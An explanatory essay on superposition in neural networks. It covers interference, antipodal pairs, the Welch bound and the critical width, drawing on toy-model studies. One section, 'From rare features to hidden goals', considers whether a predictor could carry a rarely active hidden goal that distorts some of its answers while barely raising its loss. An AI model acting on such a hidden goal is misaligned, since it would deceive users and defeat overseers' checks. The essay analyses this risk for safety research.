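# What it costs a neural network to store extra, rarely active features in superposition

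## What are superposition and interference, and why do they bear on hidden goals?

Superposition means that a neural network represents more properties of its input, called features, than it has dimensions to hold them. In a language model, one feature might be that the text is in French, and another that the current word refers to a particular famous person. Each layer of the network turns an input into a list of m numbers, called activations, where m is the layer's width. These numbers define an arrow in a space of m dimensions. A common assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in this space. The activations are then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

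A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of features in the data, n, is usually far larger. If a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This error is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration that trained networks represent extra features even though doing so causes interference. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with m, so there is room for many extra features.

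Whether superposition is worth the interference depends on how often features are active. The firing probability of a feature, p, is the share of inputs on which it is active, and a feature with a small p is called rare, or sparse. The firing probabilities of all the features add up to the mean active count, Ē, the average number of features active on one input. Most words in a text do not refer to any given person, so a feature representing that person would rarely be active. A language model may therefore need an enormous number of features while only a few are active at once.

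Elhage and colleagues concede that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Superposition is easy to confuse with the fact that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple rotation can produce such neurons. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions still do not overlap, so the features do not interfere. The survey therefore defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

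### Three colours in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it by representing red, green and blue as arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At 120 degrees it is −1/2.

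If the input is pure red at strength 1, a reading along the red arrow correctly gives 1. Readings along the green and blue arrows give −1/2 each, although neither colour is present. This is alternating interference, in which an active feature produces a nonzero reading for an absent one. Colours cannot have negative strength, so the decoder can recover pure red exactly here by replacing every negative reading with zero.

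When red and green appear together at full strength, each subtracts 1/2 from the other's reading, so both read 1/2 instead of 1. This is simultaneous interference, and clipping negative readings doesn't reduce it. A better decoder could still recover the right strengths, because the position in the plane identifies any mixture of at most two colours. If all three colours can appear together, no decoder can always do this, because different mixtures can land on the same point. Red, green and blue at equal strength cancel to zero, so white lands on the same point as black, and a dark red lands on the same point as a salmon pink.

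How much this matters depends on the firing probability. If each colour appears on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 3% of inputs contain exactly one colour and about 0.03% contain two or more. The arrangement is exact when one colour is present and goes wrong only when two or more are. If the colours were present on most inputs, it would go wrong most of the time.

### The toy model

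Elhage and colleagues turned this picture into a small network that they could train, and most later theory starts from it. The input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, and its column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The hidden vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, uses the same directions to read the features back from h. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

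Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which here is the mean squared error, the squared difference between yᵢ and xᵢ summed over features and averaged over inputs. Elhage and colleagues weight each feature's error by its importance, since some features matter more to a task than others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same network with all features equally important and with strengths from 0 to 2.

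Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ, with the sum over all other features j.

The first term is the signal, which is correct when wᵢ has length one. The second is interference, in which every other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with feature i. When feature i is absent and that sum is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, leaving no error, as with the colours. If the sum is positive but small, a slightly negative bias bᵢ can push the reading below zero, so the ReLU removes it too.

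Ivanitskiy and colleagues work through a case with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of directions overlaps by either 1/7 or −1/7. Six features are active, each at strength 1. The other 44 should read zero, but many do not. However, none of them reads above 6/7, and all six active features do, so a bias of −6/7 followed by the ReLU leaves only the active six. The bias also reduces their readings to well below 1, so the network has to scale them back up, which it can do with longer direction vectors.

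The bias that filters out noise also subtracts the same amount from real features, so a weak one may vanish along with the noise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid this by letting features be only on or off. In the toy model, feature strengths vary continuously, so training has to balance letting noise through against weakening real signals.

### Five features in two dimensions

In their best-known demonstration, Elhage and colleagues train a toy model to represent five features of different importance in only two dimensions, and vary how sparse the features are. When the features are dense, the trained network places the two most important at right angles and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity (p = 0.2, or an average of one active feature per input), it represents the four most important as two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in opposite directions.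 At 90% sparsity (p = 0.1), it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The two features in a pair point in opposite directions and overlap by −1, so when only one is active, the ReLU sets the other's output to zero. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about +0.31, so some of the interference is positive and the ReLU alone doesn't remove it. The trained networks compensate as the previous example would suggest, with slightly negative biases and direction vectors a little longer than one. The same progression appears in larger versions. With 20 features and five dimensions, superposition starts among the less important features as sparsity rises and only gradually reaches the most important.

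A network without the ReLU behaves quite differently. Elhage and colleagues trained this linear version for comparison, and it always keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. This is what principal component analysis does, the standard statistical method for compressing data into fewer dimensions. To explain the result they adapt an earlier formula for linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

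Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In the linear case the second sum always eats up whatever the first one gains beyond m features.

The three colours show why. Without a ReLU, pure red in the triangle produces errors of −1/2 on green and on blue, a squared error of 1/2. Pure green and pure blue do the same, so the total over the three cases is 3/2. A network that stores red and green at right angles and ignores blue makes an error only on pure blue, for a total of 1. Shorter arrows can bring the triangle's total down to 1, but no lower. Making the colours rarer does not help the linear network, because interference occurs every time a single colour appears, which is also when the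 network benefits from representing that colour. With a ReLU, the triangle has no error in any of the three cases. The remaining error comes from inputs where colours coincide, and sparsity reduces it.

A network can still fail to represent a rare feature. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features with p = 0.05, arranged as a pentagon, and made one of them rarer. At first the other four moved towards it and took over some of its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. A rare feature interferes less with the others, but the network also gains less from representing it, so any account of the trade-off has to include both effects.

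Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results extend beyond toy models. The basic model treats features as independent, which real features are not. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between correlated features can be constructive, because when words tend to occur together, each can help the network reconstruct the others. The mathematics is better established, since it overlaps with compressed sensing, the older study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements.

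### From rare features to hidden goals

A predictor is a network meant to give accurate answers, such as the probability that a statement is true. Some AI safety researchers worry that a predictor could acquire a hidden goal, an aim that its designers did not intend and that leads it to distort some of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of training predictors that is meant to prevent this. The paper uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified.

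Suppose that a hidden goal affects a network's answers only in rare situations. The network would need features that detect those situations, and circuits, meaning sets of weights that compute something from features, to change the answer when they occur. These features and circuits would rarely be active, so they seem a lot like the rare features of the toy model. If a network can add a rare feature with very little increase in loss, it might be able to add a rarely active goal with very little increase too. If so, a low loss is poor evidence that a predictor has no hidden goal, because predictors with and without one would have almost the same loss.

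Showing that the machinery adds little to a network's loss does not show that training is likely to produce it. The first claim compares the losses of two finished networks, one with the machinery and one without. The second needs a reason why training would build the machinery, or leave it in place once it was there. The toy model hides this difference because its loss rewards the network for reproducing every feature in the input, including rare ones, which pushes training to make room for them. A predictor's loss does not reward distorted answers, and it penalises them where the distortion shows up in the training data.

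Training may never reach a configuration, even if it would lower the loss. Elhage and colleagues found that in two dimensions gradient descent, the usual training method, had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another. They had to train each model several times and keep the best to get clean results. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate how rare dangerous predictors are at a given level of loss from whether training pushes towards them. If dormant machinery raised the loss only slightly, some dangerous predictors would have a low loss. We would still need separate arguments about how common they are among predictors that do equally well, and whether training would ever arrive at one.

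## What does one extra rare feature cost in loss?

Suppose a toy model represents m features, each along its own axis, and ignores the rest. The m directions don't overlap, so the network reproduces those features exactly. We can find how one more feature affects the loss by comparing this network with one that also represents feature m + 1. Guo and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix to prove that a network without superposition is never optimal when features are rare and independent.

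### What the network gains

If a network ignores a feature, its output for that feature is the same constant, b, on every input. Let the feature be active with probability p, at a strength v that has mean v̄ and variance σ². When the feature is active, the squared error is (b − v)², and when it is absent, the squared error is b². The average over all inputs is

b² − 2pbv̄ + p(v̄² + σ²).

This is smallest when b = pv̄, which is the feature's average value over all inputs. The loss from ignoring the feature is then

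p(v̄² + σ²) − p²v̄².

A network that represents the feature perfectly avoids this loss, so the formula also gives the gain from representing it. Guo and colleagues use strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, which have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3, so the gain is (4/3)p − p².

The p² term hardly matters for a rare feature, and trained networks typically don't reach the best constant, pv̄, anyway. Guo and colleagues find that the biases of ignored features usually settle below zero. Once such a bias is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes in the bias no longer affect the loss, so gradient descent stops updating it.

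### What the network pays

All m axes are already in use, so the new feature has to overlap with at least one existing feature. Guo and colleagues point it directly opposite feature m, making the two an antipodal pair. Both directions have length one and both biases are zero. The other m − 1 features are at right angles to the pair, so the new feature doesn't affect them.

If neither feature in the pair is active, both readings are correctly zero. If only feature m is active, at strength v, the readings are v and −v. The ReLU turns −v into zero, so both outputs are correct. The same happens if only feature m + 1 is active. Errors arise only when both are active, because they partly cancel. For example, if feature m has strength 1.5 and feature m + 1 has strength 0.5, they add up to 1.0 in the direction of feature m. The network then outputs 1.0 for feature m and 0 for feature m + 1, so each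 output is 0.5 too low.

In general, both outputs are too low by the strength of the weaker feature. The squared error is therefore twice the square of that strength, and the cost of adding the feature is

P(both) × the average of 2 min(vₘ, vₘ₊₁)²,

where P(both) is the probability that the two features are active on the same input. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the square of the weaker strength averages 2/3, so the cost is (4/3)P(both). If the features are independent and equally rare, P(both) is p², and the cost is (4/3)p².

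Guo and colleagues need only the orders of magnitude for their proof. The gain is proportional to p and the added loss to p². The figures below are not in their paper, but follow from their formulas by simple arithmetic.

| Firing probability of each feature | Gain | Cost | Cost as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.0133 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.00013 | 1% |
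| 0.0001 | 0.000133 | 0.000000013 | 0.01% |

Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the gain 100 times smaller and the added loss 10,000 times smaller. The pair stops being worthwhile only when p exceeds 4/7 (about 57%), and a feature active that often isn't rare.

The antipodal pair is one of many possible arrangements, and its main advantage is that its loss is easy to calculate. If another arrangement represents the same m + 1 features with less error, the added loss is smaller, so (4/3)p² is an upper bound. Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an approximation in which a few extra features overlap slightly with all the others, instead of each having one partner. The gain per extra feature is again proportional to p and the added loss to p².

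The table assumes that both features in the pair are equally rare. If the new feature fires with probability q and its partner with probability P, the cost is (4/3)qP and the gain is (4/3)q − q². For small q, the cost is roughly P times the gain. For a feature that fires on one input in 10,000, the cost is about a tenth of the gain if its partner fires on one input in ten, and about a ten-thousandth if its partner is equally rare. Making the new feature rarer therefore reduces the absolute cost, but the cost relative to the gain depends on how often the partner fires.

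### Alternating and simultaneous interference

The ReLU removes the antipodal pair's alternating interference, so all of the pair's loss comes from simultaneous interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains why rarity affects these two kinds of error so differently.

Consider two features, A and B, which are either on at strength 1 or off, and whose directions overlap by +0.3. The reading along A's direction is 0 if both are off, 0.3 if only B is on, 1 if only A is on, and 1.3 if both are on. To handle alternating interference, where only one feature is on at a time, the network has to separate 0.3 from 1, which a negative bias and a ReLU can do fairly easily. To handle simultaneous interference, where both are on, it has to give the same output for 1 and 1.3 while still giving zero for 0.3. A single ReLU can't do this, because above its threshold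 its output keeps rising with its input. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the smooth activation functions in language models have much the same difficulty.

The two kinds of error also differ in how often they occur. If A and B are independent and each fires with probability p, exactly one is active (alternating interference) on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of inputs, and both are active (simultaneous interference) on p². The gain from representing a feature is roughly proportional to p. Making both features ten times rarer therefore divides the gain and the loss from alternating interference by about ten, so their ratio stays about the same. The loss from simultaneous interference falls a hundredfold. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference is the main factor in whether a network uses superposition, and that it is not an issue for sufficiently rare and uncorrelated features.

 

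That conclusion holds only if the network can first filter out most of the alternating interference. Without a ReLU, rarity does not help, as the three-colour example showed. Even with the best biases, an antipodal pair with directions of length one adds exactly twice as much loss as it removes, whether p is 0.1 or 0.0001.

Elhage and colleagues separate the same two effects by grouping inputs by the number of active features. If each of n features fires independently with probability p, a particular set of k features is active and the rest inactive on a share pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ of inputs. As p approaches zero, the loss comes mostly from inputs with at most one active feature, where simultaneous interference is impossible.

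Filtering is harder when features vary in strength, because a weak feature can be mistaken for noise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect features with continuous strengths to interfere more than on-or-off features. They point out that Elhage and colleagues, who used continuous strengths, rarely saw more than five features in two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that memorise individual examples, which act like on-or-off features, and fitted many more into two dimensions with little loss. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is confounded, because memorised examples also never occur together.

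An antipodal pair avoids the problem even with continuous strengths, because its two features overlap negatively. But m dimensions can hold only m such pairs at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than 2m features must have other kinds of overlap.

### Features that fire together, or never do

The antipodal formula also covers features that are not independent, because only P(both) changes. Suppose each feature in the pair has p = 0.01. If they are independent, the partner is active on 1% of the inputs where the new feature is active, and interference adds loss equal to about 1% of the gain. If the partner is active on half of those inputs, the added loss rises to 0.0067, about half of the gain. If the two always fire together, the added loss is 0.0133, slightly more than the gain, so the total loss would be lower if the network ignored one of them.

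This matters for rare features because many of them are special cases of common ones. A feature for a particular French novelist would be active mostly in text about literature, so placing it opposite a feature for literary text would add a lot to the loss, even though the novelist rarely comes up. Placing it opposite a feature for, say, computer code would add far less.

Training tends to find such arrangements in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with two dimensions and two pairs of features, where the features in each pair were always active together. The trained networks put the features of each pair at right angles, so each feature pointed opposite one from the other pair. In a larger model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features, each group formed its own set of nearly perpendicular directions, and features overlapped with those in the other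 group.

With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there is no room to put every pair at right angles, so the networks placed the two features of a pair side by side. The antipodal formula overstates the added loss here, because features that fire together can share a direction. If two features always fire together, the network can output the average of their strengths for both. When the strengths are independent and between 0 and 2, this gives a total squared error of p/3, a quarter of the antipodal error. Elhage and colleagues found that networks merge correlated features this way when the features are common enough. The network kept all six features distinct, in a hexagon, when each of the three pairs was active on at most about 5% of inputs, and had merged every pair into a single direction once the pairs were active on more than about 25%.

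*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds that this kind of helpful overlap is more common in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Features that tend to occur together get similar directions, while the ReLU still suppresses false readings of absent features. The paper argues that this explains why related concepts form clusters in real language models, a pattern that treating interference as pure noise does not explain.

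Correlation can still increase the loss when it has no such structure. Guo and colleagues tested toy models with 10,000 features in which the number of active features varied more from input to input than it would if the features were independent. They chose the active features at random, so every pair of features was equally correlated. In the results they show, an average of 20 features were active at once. As the variation increased, networks had to be wider to represent every feature, and those wide enough to do so had a higher loss. Guo and colleagues expect this to change at the extreme, because if all features could only fire together, one direction would be enough to signal that they were present.

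If two features can never be active together, P(both) is zero, so storing them as an antipodal pair adds no interference loss, and the gain stays the same. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on two pairs of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions, the features in each pair pointed in opposite directions.

Language contains a huge number of mutually exclusive features, such as those for particular n-grams, which are sequences of n words or word fragments. Only one two-word sequence can end at any given point in a text, so the features for "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both be active there. Gurnee and colleagues looked for features for 21 such compounds in the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found many neurons that responded to a particular compound but not to its two words separately, though these neurons also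 responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases.

One neuron of this kind can't identify "social security" on its own, but when Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three such neurons from the same layer, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases, but these differ between neurons, so only "social security" activates all three strongly. This fits the prediction that overlapping mutually exclusive features adds little to the loss. The experiment doesn't test the formula for that added loss, because it didn't measure the loss and because these neurons compute the feature as well as store it.

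### Ignored, overlapping or given a dimension

A trained toy model can ignore an extra feature, represent it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. To see what determines the outcome, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and only one dimension. They kept the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance of the second, I, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the features' shared firing probability from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

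They compared the results with a simple theory that considers three configurations: representing only the first feature, representing only the second, or making the two an antipodal pair. The network should end up in whichever has the lowest loss. The formulas above give the three losses, up to a constant that depends on the scale of the strengths:

- ignoring the second feature costs I × ((4/3)p − p²)
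- ignoring the first feature costs (4/3)p − p²
- the antipodal pair costs (1 + I) × (2/3)p², since each feature suffers half of the error and the loss weights each half by that feature's importance.

If the second feature is less important, storing the pair gives a lower loss than ignoring the second feature when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For equally important features, this threshold is the 57% found earlier. It falls to 16% if the second feature is ten times less important, and to about 2% if it is a hundred times less important. If the second feature is more important, the same thresholds apply with the roles reversed, and above them the network uses its only dimension for the second feature and ignores the first.

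Superposition lowers the loss for any feature with importance above zero if the feature is rare enough, and less important features have to be rarer. Representing a feature with zero importance only adds (2/3)p² to the loss, through the errors it causes in its partner.

The boundaries between the three outcomes are sharp in both the theory and the trained networks. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. The loss of each configuration changes smoothly with p and I, but the best configuration switches suddenly where two of the loss curves cross.

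When the experiment is repeated with three features in two dimensions, an important extra feature can also have a dimension to itself while the other two share the remaining one as an antipodal pair. A network can therefore make room for one feature by pushing others into superposition, without dropping any.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that look like the third outcome, because they seem to respond only to one broad context, such as French text or Go code. These contexts matter for predicting almost every word of a document, so avoiding interference may be worth a whole neuron. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron has only one role. If it also responded to some very rare feature, random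 samples of text would probably not reveal it.

The phase diagram varies the firing probability of all features together. If features differ in firing probability, a rare one resembles an unimportant one, because the gain from representing it is small. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally important features whose firing probabilities followed a power law. When the network was too narrow to represent them all, it was more likely to represent the more frequent ones. As the width increased, the network added features roughly in order from most to least frequent.

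## How does the cost grow as more features share the same width?

When features are stored in antipodal pairs, each feature interferes only with its partner, but m dimensions have room for only m such pairs. If a network represents 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each feature's direction must overlap slightly with many others. Dozens of these overlapping features may be active on the same input, and the small errors they cause add up in the value read for each feature.

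### Why the overlaps cannot all be small

If n directions of length one share m dimensions, their squared overlap, averaged over all pairs, is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. It can be derived from the n × n matrix of overlaps, WᵀW. Each direction overlaps with itself by 1, so the diagonal adds up to n. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, the matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and these also add up to n. Their squares therefore add up to at least n²/m, with equality when all m are equal. The squares of the matrix entries have the same sum. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the bound.

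The three colours in a plane meet the bound exactly. For n = 3 and m = 2 the bound is 1/4, and each overlap is −1/2, which squares to 1/4. The 50 features in 25 dimensions, with overlaps of 1/7 or −1/7, also meet it. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least 0.0009, so a typical overlap is about 0.03. Doubling the number of features raises the bound only to 0.00095, and it never exceeds 1/m, here 0.001. Once n is many times m, adding features hardly makes the overlaps worse.

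Directions chosen at random are already close to the bound, because their average squared overlap is 1/m. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found that random directions come within 0.05% of the bound with the best linear decoder. All 40 sets of directions they examined from trained language models were further from the bound than random ones, exceeding it by 0.6% to 20%. The excess measures how unevenly the features share the m dimensions.

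### How the overlaps add up

Guo and colleagues call the total interference in a reading crosstalk noise. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so the contributions of the active features partly cancel, and the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of active features. If strengths have mean v̄ and variance σ², and n is much larger than m, the variance is about

(Ē/m)(v̄² + σ²).

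When n = 10,000, m = 1,000, Ē = 50 and strengths lie between 0 and 2 (so v̄ = 1 and σ² = 1/3), the noise has a variance of about 0.06. Its typical size is 0.24, about a quarter of the average feature's strength. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, the noise would be about 1.5, which would exceed the strength of most features.

The number of features no longer appears in the formula. With twice as many features and the same Ē, each feature overlaps with twice as many others, but each of those is active half as often.

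On a typical input, about 9,950 of the 10,000 readings should be zero, so anything they contain is noise. A negative bias and the ReLU remove most of it. Guo and colleagues treat the noise as Gaussian and work out the best bias. This bias has to be more negative when there are more absent features for each active one, and as n/Ē grows it approaches √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations below zero.

Longer direction vectors make up for the bias on average, but no single length corrects weak and strong active features alike, so an error proportional to σ² remains. The loss for each represented feature is then about

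(2σ²Ē² / (mn)) log(n/Ē).

One factor of Ē comes from how often the feature is active (Ē/n), and the other comes from the noise variance. A dropped feature has the loss from the previous calculation, (4/3)p − p², where p = Ē/n.

The figures in the table are estimates, calculated by applying both formulas to strengths between 0 and 2. The formula for represented features holds in the limit where Ē is large, m is much larger than Ē, and n is much larger than m, but in the first row n is only ten times m.

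| n | Ē | m | Loss per represented feature | Loss per dropped feature | Summed loss if all are represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0066 | 8.8 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0033 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0132 | 30.7 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0066 | 4.4 |

In the first row, a network without superposition would represent 1,000 features perfectly and drop the other 9,000, for a summed loss of about 60. Representing all 10,000 in superposition reduces the loss to about 9. Doubling the number of features while Ē stays the same raises the summed loss by only about 13%, while doubling Ē makes it three and a half times as large. The loss therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total.

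### The critical width

Each added feature has its own loss and adds noise to the reading of every other feature. In the first row of the table, the added feature's own loss is about 0.0009, and the extra loss it causes across all the others totals about the same. Together they come to 0.0018, about 27% of the 0.0066 that the network gains by representing the feature.

For an antipodal pair with the same firing probability, 0.005, the cost would be only about 0.5% of the gain, because each feature's only partner is rarely active. In the crowded network, about fifty other features are active at any time, and the new feature overlaps slightly with nearly all of them. Making every feature rarer does not reduce the cost below 27% of the gain if the number of features grows to keep Ē the same.

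The cost rises as the network gets narrower, while the gain stays the same. The critical width, m*, is the point where representing the last feature costs as much as it gains. Guo and colleagues derive the approximation

m* = (4σ² / (v̄² + σ²)) Ē log(n/Ē).

For strengths between 0 and 2, this is Ē log(n/Ē), or about 265 in the example. At that width, a represented feature has half the loss of a dropped one. Representing another feature would still not reduce the total loss, because the other half would be added to the losses of the features already represented.

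Below the critical width m*, the network drops some features and represents the others well, even if all are equally frequent and important. Each feature it drops makes the rest less noisy. Far below m*, dropped features account for most of the loss, which is about (Ē/n)(v̄² + σ²) per feature. The loss grows linearly with Ē and hardly depends on the width. Far above m*, every feature is represented and the loss comes from crosstalk. This loss grows roughly as Ē² and falls as 1/m, a trend that Guo and colleagues note also appears in open-source language models.

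### What the trained networks did

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on toy models with 10,000 features. Each training step used fresh random inputs, so the networks could not memorise a fixed dataset. They counted represented features with the ratio (Σ|wᵢ|²)² / Σ|wᵢ|⁴, where |wᵢ| is the length of feature i's direction vector. When all the nonzero vectors have the same length, this ratio equals the number of nonzero vectors.

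With Ē = 50, the vectors in narrow networks had lengths close to either zero or one. The number of features with length near one always exceeded the width m, so even networks that dropped features used superposition. This number rose smoothly with m until the network represented every feature. In the plots, the narrowest network that represents every feature has m = 350, somewhat above the 265 that the formula gives. Near this transition, the loss went from declining slowly to falling roughly as 1/m.

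They then varied Ē as well. The critical widths lined up when divided by Ē log(n/Ē), and the loss grew about linearly with Ē in networks below the transition and about quadratically in networks above it. They ran most settings only once, but where they repeated a setting ten times, the results barely differed.

The constant in front of Ē log(n/Ē) is less reliable than the scaling. According to the formula, m* should rise when feature strengths vary more, but in the trained networks it fell. Solving the theory numerically, without the final simplifications, reproduces the fall.

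The measured loss was also slightly lower than predicted. Training cannot reduce the noise variance below the Welch bound, but it can reshape the distribution so that large positive errors, which pass through the ReLU, are less common than under a bell curve. This improvement disappears as n/m grows. When Guo and colleagues left the directions at their random starting values and trained only one shared length and one shared bias, the loss followed the same trend. Most of the benefit of superposition in this setting therefore does not depend on learning the directions.

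### Why rare features come last

The gain from representing a feature is proportional to how often it fires. The error in the feature's own reading while it is active and the noise it adds to other readings are proportional to this too. In the example, the added noise cancels about 13% of the gain, however rare the feature is. But on all the inputs where a rare feature is absent, its reading picks up as much noise as a common feature's does, and removing that noise takes a stricter threshold. The total cost therefore shrinks more slowly than the gain as features get rarer, so a network without enough width for all its features does best to drop the rarest ones.

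Guo and colleagues made the firing probability of feature i proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε made the features' frequencies more unequal. Raising ε increased the width needed to represent every feature, because representing the rarest ones became less worthwhile. It also lowered the loss at a given width, because the network could give frequent features more room.

Each feature has a leverage score between 0 and 1, which measures its share of the space. The scores add up to the width m, and a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to roughly one divided by its score. A feature with a larger share therefore picks up less noise. In trained networks, more frequent features had larger shares, shorter direction vectors and biases closer to zero. The theory predicts these three differences but overestimates their size.

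These measurements used ε = 0.2, where the most frequent feature fires about five times as often as the average and the rarest about 80% as often, so they provide little evidence about extremely rare features. Guo and colleagues also tried ε = 2 with an average of one active feature, so that the rarest fires on about six inputs in a billion. In that case, the features no longer divided cleanly into represented and dropped ones, and the lengths of their vectors varied continuously from common to rare. The reported batch size and number of steps imply that each network was trained on about 300 million inputs, so the rarest feature was active about twice during training. The network may therefore not have learned the lowest-loss arrangement for that feature.

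### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the competition between features as the division of a fixed budget. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension devoted to it:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the sum over all features j, including i itself.

A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. Two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension (an antipodal pair) have 1/2 each, and five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions have 2/5 each. The total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, so 10,000 features that share 1,000 dimensions equally have at most 1/10 each.

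If a little more capacity would reduce the loss on feature A more than on feature B, the network could lower its total loss by moving capacity from B to A. In the best allocation, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature stays at 0 if any capacity it could receive would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

Whether features should share dimensions depends on whether capacity has diminishing or increasing returns. If each addition of capacity to a feature helps less than the one before, it is best to spread capacity over many features. If each addition helps more, the network should give some features a full dimension and others nothing. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out in a simpler model than the toy model, one that predicts a weighted sum of the squared inputs instead of the inputs themselves. In that model, returns are increasing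 for dense features and diminishing for sparse ones. The sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, giving it a shared dimension and giving it a full dimension appear where its optimal capacity reaches 0 or 1.

Guo and colleagues' results with identical features suggest a mixture of the two. Narrow networks drop some of the features completely, but if returns diminished from the start, all the features would receive equal shares at every width. Presumably, a feature with a very small share is lost in the noise and barely reduces the loss. Returns diminish only once the share is large enough for the feature to be readable.

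An extra rare feature therefore takes capacity from other features, unless the network has some to spare. The loss stays low because the network can take that capacity from where it reduces the loss least. Scherlis and colleagues suspect that a messier version of this competition occurs in large models, but they don't have a definition of capacity that works for every architecture and loss function.

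### Bounds on the loss without the Gaussian approximation

The formulas of Guo and colleagues treat the noise as Gaussian. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, avoid this by studying a network whose loss is easier to bound. The network raises each reading to an odd power k instead of using a bias and a ReLU. With k = 3, a reading of 0.1 becomes 0.001 while a reading of 1 stays at 1, so the power suppresses small errors much as a threshold does. Feature strengths are equally likely to be positive or negative, and there are more than mᵏ features.

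Their theorem bounds how much the network can reduce its loss compared with always outputting zero. Without superposition, the reduction is at most of order pm, since the network can represent only m features. The same limit applies to a linear network, where k = 1. With superposition, the largest possible reduction is at most of order pmᵏ, and at least of the order of the smaller of pmᵏ and mp^(1/k). These two bounds agree when p is below m⁻ᵏ, and the network then reduces its loss as much as if it had about mᵏ dimensions instead of m. For m = 10 and k = 3, the network can represent on the order of 1,000 features instead of 10, provided that each is active on at most one input in 1,000.

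The saving stops at about mᵏ features because the features overlap. In a good arrangement, each overlap is about 1/√m, so after the activation raises readings to the kth power, a single active feature produces a squared error of about m⁻ᵏ on each absent one. Across mᵏ features, these errors add up to about as much as the signal. A ReLU with a bias can hold more features because it sets small readings to exactly zero instead of only shrinking them.

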